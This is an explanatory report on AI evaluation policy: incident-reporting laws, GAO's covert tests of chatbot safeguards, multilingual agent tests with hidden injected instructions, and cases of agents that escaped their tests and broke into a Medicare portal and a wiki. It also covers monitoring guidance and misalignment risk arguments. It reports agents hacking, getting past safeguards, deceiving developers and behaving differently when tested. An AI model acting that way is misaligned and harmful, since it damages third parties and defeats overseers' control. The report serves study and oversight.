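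Both readings can be true, because a regulator can use the same test to suppress dissent and to protect privacy. Failure rates for each of the 31 types would help show which purpose matters more in practice. If most rejected chatbots had failed on politics, that would support the critics much more strongly than the wording of a standard can.

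## Incident reports and tests of products in use

Hacking ranges, uplift trials and filing tests take place under conditions the testers choose. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that testing before release cannot fully show how a system will behave, because its behaviour also depends on the users, data and other software it encounters in use. Governments therefore also look for harm after release. Some require developers to report it, some draw on databases of incidents reported in the news, and in 2026 an American agency had its investigators pose as ordinary users. Officials can learn of harm in any of these ways without knowing how the model scored on a test of ability.

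### Reports to American states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

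- Someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

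The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, but the law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model because of a report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, defines incidents much as California does, and gives developers only 72 hours to report one. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee these companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

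A short deadline gives officials a better chance of warning others while an attack is under way. But three days into an incident, a company may not know which systems an agent entered, so early reports will contain more mistakes. California's 15-day deadline allows a fuller report, but it may arrive too late to help the next victim.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state. A company can only report the incidents it notices, and an auditor could check whether it looks for them at all. That would make it harder for a company to satisfy the other duties by keeping poor records.

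How a rule defines a reportable incident matters more than how soon the report is due. Suppose an agent breaks into a government website and copies non-public files. California would probably not require a report, because no one was killed or injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. Its deception clause would apply only if the agent had also tricked its developer in a way that suggested a risk of catastrophe. The EU's code, by contrast, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A narrow definition means less paperwork for companies and fewer trivial reports for officials to read, but it also excludes most of the events that could warn of a worse one.

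### Counting events in the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

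This breadth is the method's main advantage. The monitor can record harms that nobody predicted, whether they involve a weak model or a frontier one. In the same week, it could record a wrongful arrest, a fake video and a hacked company.

The number of events it finds is not a rate of harm, however. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm reaches the news:

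events counted = U × h × r

where U is the number of uses, h is the number of harmful events per use, and r is the share of those events that journalists report and the software recognises. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (U) | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful events per 100,000 uses (h) | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 300 |
| Share that reaches the database (r) | 10% | 20% |
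| Events counted | 20 | 60 |

The count triples, while the true number of harmful events rises by half and each use becomes half as risky. A minister who saw only the bottom row could wrongly conclude that each use had become riskier. The share that reaches the news also varies by type of harm. A chatbot's role in a death attracts reporters, but someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may never learn why.

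The AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, accepts submissions from anyone. It stores each press article as a report, and several reports can concern one incident, so the number of reports differs from the number of incidents. One stored article is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). Its headline describes officials' concern about a product. That concern is useful to a government choosing software but does not establish that the product hurt anyone, so researchers have to read the entries in such archives before counting them.

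### Investigators posing as ordinary users

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots in the spring of 2026 without telling their makers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public on 18 November, describes the design of the tests.

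Investigators consulted usage statistics to identify the four most-used services, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They worked with experts to choose two scenarios: an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two services to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers cannot tell which service gave which result. They then tried to obtain a workable plan from each service and checked parts of the plans through research, site visits and interviews with specialists.

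All four services produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The plans contained some errors, including mistakes about the sites in two cases (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

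GAO tested the whole product as customers use it, including filters and account checks. AISI and CAISI often test models with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. The companies didn't know about GAO's test, so they couldn't treat the testers differently from anyone else.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each service. The study shows that the safeguards of all four services can fail, but it cannot rank the services or show how often an attacker would get past them, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

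The study had no comparison group either, such as a second team given the same task with only a search engine, so it did not measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the danger is how fast the services assembled it, within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim is plausible, but the study did not test it, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators could safely check only parts of the plans, so the study shows less about whether a real attacker could carry one out.

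The companies mostly replied that they were still improving their products. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but wrote that it could not verify the findings. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. GAO withheld specific results from the public to prevent misuse and, according to ABC News, shared its findings with companies that asked.

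Google's objection is partly fair, because a result from April cannot show that the November models have the same weakness. But GAO's test took less than half a day per service, so the agency could repeat it on new versions far more easily than researchers could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks.

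Earlier tests gave good reason to expect GAO's result, because AISI had already found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. Scores for advanced biology or hacking would have been less useful for predicting it, because neither of GAO's scenarios required a model with the most advanced abilities in those subjects.

ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that one leading AI company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles using its model. A shooting takes little technical knowledge, so a threshold based on weapons expertise could miss a chatbot that helps plan one. The missile case shows that an attempt at misuse can fail before it leads to harm.

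### Agents that left their tests

The GAO study concerned people who misuse a model. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident, in which agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

In August, AISI and OpenAI disclosed more incidents on the same day. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and in another, an agent broke into a real website (Constantin 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Capability tests are meant to find dangers before they hurt anyone, but these tests created victims who had not agreed to take part, and some of the testers worked for a government.

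Companies did not always announce the incidents themselves. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson 2026) describes the framework as a way to report model behaviour that departs from what the company intended.

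By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

A developer that searches its records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI has published nineteen cases, but that does not mean its agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has published none. Companies therefore have a reason not to look, which is perhaps the best argument for audits like those Illinois will require. Late discovery also limits reporting laws, since a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner.

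### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker 2026) reports that it reached public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

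Some of the delay may have arisen inside the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. A report only helps if the official who receives it knows whom to warn, and a deadline for companies does not ensure that.

The agent was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026)). An agent in a hacking exercise has instructions to attack something and may mistake a real system for part of the exercise, but a request for health research gives no such reason to break into a website. Because these events can happen outside hacking tests, a developer cannot prevent them just by guarding those tests more closely.

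### Could earlier tests have foreseen these events?

By April 2026 AISI knew that a frontier model could sometimes take over a simulated company network, so the ability behind the summer's break-ins was no surprise. But the scores did not measure how often an agent would use that ability without permission.

| Event | Warning from tests of ability | Test that might have given a better warning |
|---|---|---|
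| Break-ins during hacking tests | Strong: models could already attack whole networks | A rehearsal on a sealed copy of the internet, with systems marked as off limits |
| German wiki forum | Probably weak: outsiders can usually edit a wiki without any hacking | Observing whether agents respect a site's rules |
| Medicare portal | Partial: the skill was known, but not the likelihood of its use in research | Everyday research tasks in which some useful files are locked |
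| Attack plans obtained by GAO | Weak: the information already existed | Attempts to get past the safeguards of the finished product |

Even a suitable rehearsal needs many runs. In AISI's July incident, agents acted without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run of a rehearsal had the same 8% chance, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no such behaviour in n runs would be

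(1 − 0.08)^n

With ten runs, the number AISI normally uses on "The Last Ones", testers would miss the behaviour about 43% of the time. They would need roughly 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The calculation is only a guide, because AISI's runs involved several models, and an agent that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would on the live internet.

The Medicare breach would have been harder to foresee. Developers can run one hacking challenge 35 times, but people give agents an enormous variety of ordinary tasks, and a rare behaviour may appear in only a few of them. Suppose an agent breaks into something once in 100,000 research tasks. No practical test before release would reliably find this, yet a service that handles a million such tasks a week would produce about ten break-ins. Monitoring the agent in use is a more realistic way to find behaviour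 this rare.

### NIST's guidance on incidents and monitoring

On 16 October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) says they are aimed especially at models that developers have not yet released and those with reduced safeguards, the conditions under which AISI's agents escaped.

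The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's limits or security measures. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an event can count even if it affects no outsider. An agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker falls outside the definition, because somebody did direct it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

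This definition is much wider than California's. The Medicare breach would probably qualify even though no one was hurt, provided nobody had told the agent to enter the portal. Including near-misses also lets a company learn from an agent's failed attempts to get into systems it isn't authorized to enter.

The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

1. Prepare. Give agents only the access they need, restrict their connections to a list of approved sites where possible, and build a means of stopping them quickly. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the security around them.
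2. Detect. Monitor for unexpected activity and make sure that the monitoring itself is secure.
3. Respond. Keep the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
4. Recover. Check and strengthen the containment before letting agents resume work.
5. Report. Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

These precautions make some tests less realistic, since a real attacker's agent would have access to the whole internet. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because AISI's Zero Energy test revealed a dangerous ability even with internet access off. But tests of how an agent behaves among real websites are harder to isolate from the internet.

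The guidance grew out of wider work on AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May that drew more than 400 people, quotes an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to build AI into existing government and company emergency plans. NIST's slides from the same workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A company could use this exchange to warn a competitor about a near-miss that no law requires it to report.

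NIST (2026) had already examined monitoring after release in a report published in March, based on three workshops and a review of earlier research. It found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring and field studies, in which researchers observe a system where people use it. Field studies could supply the total number of uses, which news databases lack. If a hospital recorded every use of an AI tool and every mistake, it could calculate how often the tool failed.

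The workshop also left open who should monitor products in use. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibility among developers, companies that deploy models, and users as a subject for further work, along with evidence collection and information sharing. This matters in practice when a company builds a product on someone else's model, because the developer may see the agent's requests without knowing what the customer intended, and the customer may never see the break-in.

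## The international network of testing institutes

Few countries have a company that builds frontier models, although people almost everywhere use them. A country without such a company has little influence over the developers, and its testing institute may lack the computing power for large tests. But it has people who speak its languages and know how its criminals work. Kenya, for example, has written tests about phishing and checked models' answers in Kiswahili through a network of ten members that share the work of testing.

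### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network began work in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join at that stage, while Kenya joined without having signed. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

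In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. Its four priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion (ANSA, *International network of AI safety institutes makes debut*, 2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a way to keep pace with the technology and build the public trust needed for adoption. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

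The new emphasis shows in the network's first guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which it completed in July. The guide covers ready-made tests that software marks automatically, most of which measure capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and propensity, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover the other methods later.

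Members have not settled how closely tests should be tied to harms. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants at the San Diego meeting left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are much the same as threat models. Risk models can tie a test to a concrete danger, but participants noted that some evaluations, such as public benchmark tests, are not designed to measure risk.

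The membership and the interest in languages stayed the same. Members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them. The attention to measurement dates back at least to a pilot in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and concentrated on lessons about testing rather than the model's results.

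The network published three joint exercises before it changed its name and apparently none in the following year. The name change may not be the cause. Some members have continued to test in pairs. Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3, and South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data.

### Agents tested in nine languages

The third exercise was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The network published its results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

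To study fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two agents, one running on a large closed model (A) and the other on a smaller open-weight model (B). Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real data or money.

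| Situation | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| Ordinary request with a hidden instruction | A file the agent reads tells it to send the user's money to someone else | Do the task and ignore the instruction |
| Ordinary request with an unnoticed risk | Post some tweets, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password or ask the user |

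Singapore ran the main tests and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff marked the agents' actions as well as their final answers. The institutes also had two more models, C and D, mark the same records to find out whether software can replace human markers.

| | Average across languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, tasks passed | 46% | 33% | 57% |
| Agent B, tasks passed | 23% | 14% | 35% |
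| Judge C, disagreement with people | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D, disagreement with people | 28% | 23% | 41% |

An agent could fail a task by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an ordinary request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate its tools. The low pass rates therefore do not mean that the agents behaved dangerously more than half the time. In English, the agents could not carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks. Because the pass rate measures both safety and competence, a more capable agent could score better on ordinary tasks without being any more cautious. France suggested recording separately how often an agent used its tools successfully.

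Small differences between languages also mean little, because the institutes ran each of the 156 tasks only once per model and language. Under the formula used earlier for uplift trials, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Safeguards seemed slightly stronger in English overall, but this was true only of model A.

### What the disagreements revealed

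The direction of a judge model's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose people pass an agent on 46 of 100 tasks and the judge's verdict differs from theirs on 23. The judge would pass the agent on 69 tasks if all its errors were too lenient, but on only 23 if all were too strict. In the exercise, the judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

Some errors came from misunderstanding the request, as when the judges classed the task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete.

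The human markers also disagreed with one another. They had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some markers chose pass or fail in doubtful cases, while others recorded that they could not judge. A better model or more computing power would not resolve such cases, because people first have to agree on what counts as harm.

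Hacking exercises are easier to mark, but their scores also depend on the test. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two other models on 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned that more capable models might respond differently, as the newest ones did in AISI's 2026 tests. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores.

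### Who runs the models

An institute can contribute to a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from marking answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the framework for scoring them.

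Kenya and Canada are the only members not documented as having run a model in any of the exercises. A lack of money cannot fully explain this, because Canada is a rich country. The published records don't show whether either institute wanted to run models and could not, or preferred to do other work.

The judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least power to change the tools, though they do not claim that this division of work caused the errors. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each one lead at least one part of an exercise.

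However, central testing is cheaper for small institutes and makes results easier to compare, because differences between languages cannot come from institutes using different software. A reasonable compromise would be for one institute to run the main test and for others to repeat parts of it, as France and South Korea did in the third exercise with their own variations.

### Singapore's emphasis on everyday harms

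Singapore puts more weight than Britain or the United States on how AI products affect ordinary users. Its published tests often check whether a model insults people, leaks their data or drops its safeguards when they write in another language.

In 2025 Singapore published the results of a red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to provoke bad answers. The exercise covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, and its organisers drew up categories of cultural bias suited to the region. Testers got past safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries' work on the subject. A company that checked only its English safeguards would have missed the problem. But the third joint exercise found no consistent advantage for English, so the size of the gap probably depends on the model and the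 task.

These tests do not cover severe dangers such as hacking. Singapore therefore benefits from a partner like AISI, which tests for those dangers. AISI in turn gains evidence about harms it rarely examines.

Singapore's institute also argues for testing whole systems, including the tools and data around a model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's advice as identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic setting, and judging both the result and how the system reached it. A bank could use this method to check whether a customer-service agent reveals account details, even if the model inside it had passed every test on its own.

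The other four institutes have different bases and roles.

| Institute | Basis | Access to models | Harms covered | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | University centre, renamed as an institute in 2024 | Ran the main multilingual and agent tests | Bias, fraud, data leaks | All three joint exercises |
| Japan | Part of a government agency, founded in 2024 | Ran models in Japanese | Unsafe answers, fraud, data leaks | Japanese sections of joint reports |
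| South Korea | Part of a state research institute, founded in 2024 | Ran variations of the agent test | Fraud, data leaks | Parts of joint reports, test with Singapore |
| Canada | Part of a ministry, founded in 2024 | No documented runs in joint tests | Fraud, data leaks, hacking | Language sections of joint reports |
| India | Government programme with universities, announced in 2025 | Outside the network | Plans centred on India's social and linguistic diversity | None with the network |

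Japan helped lead the second exercise, which tested chatbots in several languages. Its staff translated a set of safety questions into ten languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Canada's institute has also written guidance on disclosure. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it asks evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust a result, but accepts that they should withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past safeguards.

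### A common scale and country comparisons

Test scores from different institutes are hard for a minister to compare. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, offer a simpler measure. They rate AI from level 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and handling objects. Level 5 roughly means that AI matches the full range of the human ability. In its first ratings, the OECD placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

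The scale helps a government think about schools and jobs because it compares AI with abilities people use at work. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't rate hacking or knowledge of weapons separately, and its five broad levels can hide a sudden gain in a narrow skill. It also doesn't cover safeguards or the harm a system has caused, though the OECD's separate incident monitor partly fills this gap.

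*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest essay on the OECD's website, proposes common standards that leave room for local languages and uses. It also calls for testing throughout a system's life, qualified examiners, tests suited to each company's role, and a process open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. The essay presents its authors' views, not OECD policy. Shared standards would spare companies from repeating much the same test in every country, but the proposals do not specify which harms every country must test for.

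Qiao and colleagues compared governments rather than models. They assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026, and asked readers not to treat the result as a ranking. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near-misses. High-income countries did better overall. Because the assessment relies on public evidence, it can miss secret work such as the American hacking test, and it may give credit to well-documented arrangements that work badly.

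Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for warning one another about risks across borders and practising a joint response. The network cannot close this gap by issuing orders, because it has no power to make a developer hand over a model or a member act on a result. The EU AI Office can demand access under EU law, but that power does not extend to Kenya or Canada. A member that wanted to restrict a model after a joint test would have to rely on its own laws. The public report on the third exercise also did not name the models, so a hospital choosing an agent could not use the report to avoid the one that failed more often.

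## What is lost when one question comes first

No institute has the staff, money and access to examine every model for every danger, so each must choose where to start. Some start with what a model can do, because they can test that. Others start with the people a system has hurt or could hurt. Most programmes do some of both, but the starting point largely determines what they fund and what nobody examines.

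### Starting from ability

A capability test can give a result before anyone is hurt. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, major developers released new models with stronger safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies acted without proof that the models were dangerous. Incident records would have given them no evidence to act on until someone had tried to build a weapon.

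Testers can also give the same tasks to one model after another and see how fast ability is growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A count of incidents could not reveal this change, because the count rises and falls with use.

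In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue for starting from specific harms and building defences against each. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, partly, they say, because they underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Their mistake shows the value of early warning, since testing AI field by field can pick up a sudden gain that an overall impression would hide.

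### Starting from harm

An AI system can cause harm even if it has little ability. Courts in several American states have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Rost cites research that found its predictions only marginally better than those of untrained volunteers. COMPAS would come near the bottom of any capability ranking, yet the news organisation ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants. Its reporters could find this only by comparing the predictions with what defendants went on to do. The program's weakness was part of the problem, since a judge could give weight to a forecast that was little better than an untrained person's.

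Looking at the people affected can also show where better measurement would not help. The researchers who agreed on priorities in Singapore in 2026 considered the science of preventing sexual images of children comparatively mature. They thought the main obstacle was that companies had not adopted common standards and safeguards, so a more exact score for what an image generator can do would not help the children affected.

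Identifying harm also depends less on guessing the right test in advance. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries most about organisations slowly rebuilding human work around what AI can do. There is no pass mark for that, but a government could follow workers and users of public services for several years to see who ends up worse off.

The disadvantage of starting with harms is that the worst dangers have no past cases to record. Listing harms also involves guesswork. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing models. They also say cyberattacks are urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, which is a claim about capability. Choosing which harms to prepare for therefore requires some evidence about what models can do.

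### A sharper test or a wider one

A government with a limited budget can improve the test it has or extend testing to more kinds of danger. The following example is invented. Of 100 new models, 10 are dangerous. Five of the 10 are dangerous because of their hacking ability, and the other five are spread over four other fields. The number of dangerous models that testers find is

found = D × f × s

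where D is the number of dangerous models, f is the share of them that are dangerous in a field the testers cover, and s is the share of those that the test catches. A hacking test that catches 80% finds 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. A perfect hacking test finds 5. Tests in all five fields that each catch 80% find 8.

Wider testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, independently of the other tests. The hacking test alone then flags four or five of the 90 harmless models. With five tests, the chance that a harmless model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the tests together flag about 20 harmless models.

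| Testing programme | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking only, catches 80% | 4 | 6 | 4 or 5 |
| Hacking only, perfect | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five fields, each test catches 80% | 8 | 2 | About 20 |

Compared with the ordinary hacking test, the wider programme finds four more dangerous models and wrongly flags about 16 more harmless ones. That is a good trade if a flag means another week of testing and a missed model could help to kill people, but a poor one if a flag means a permanent ban. Even if each of the five tests caught only 60%, together they would find six dangerous models, one more than the perfect hacking test.

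The result depends heavily on the assumption that half the danger lies outside hacking. If nine of the 10 dangerous models were dangerous because of hacking, the ordinary hacking test would find about seven, and the wider programme would add less than one model for the same 16 false alarms. Testers cannot learn from a hacking test how much of the danger lies outside hacking, so they need evidence about harm, such as incident records and threat models.

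The specialised AI tools that scientists use for biological research are an example of danger outside the usual scope. Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore had both properties. Even with good tests, an institute that tested only general-purpose frontier models would miss all of them.

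A second stage of testing can reduce false alarms. In the invented example, experts who re-examined every flagged model might clear 90% of the harmless ones but also 5% of the dangerous ones. About two false alarms would then remain, and the programme would still find between seven and eight dangerous models.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models. The company first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. But it had overlooked another set of tests with internet access, and it discovered a fourth break-in only while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those.

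The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence that nothing else happened than the first search was, because the company no longer looked only where it expected trouble. But in the second stage, Claude reviewed the conduct of Claude models, so it could share their blind spots.

### Safe because it is not able enough

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If the model does lack that ability, the argument holds whatever the model's tendencies and however weak its safeguards.

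Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, addresses misalignment, in which a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. The report first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious damage unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment existed anyway, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would limit a catastrophe.

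Some invented figures show how much such a case can depend on its first claim. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: the model is able to cause it (5% likely), the model is severely misaligned (10%), and the safeguards fail (30%). If these are independent, the risk is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.15%

Now suppose a later model is 90% likely to have the capability, and nothing else changes. The risk rises to 2.7%, 18 times as high as before. To bring it back down, the developer would have to make misalignment 18 times less likely or improve the safeguards by as much. It might have to do more, because a more capable model could also be better at evading the safeguards.

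METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's models show how evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability becomes harder to obtain. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later signs that the model lacked the ability, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

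In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Testers need failures to learn roughly where a model's ability ends, because a success shows only that the model can do at least that much. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended project it chose poor measures of success.

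The boundary was already blurred by then. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. Such a precisely defined job is easier for an agent than research in which it must decide what is worth doing. Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to specify the kind of work as well as how long it would take people.

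By September, outsiders depended more on the developer for information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself. A blog post on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning models scored too well for the tests to reveal further progress. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

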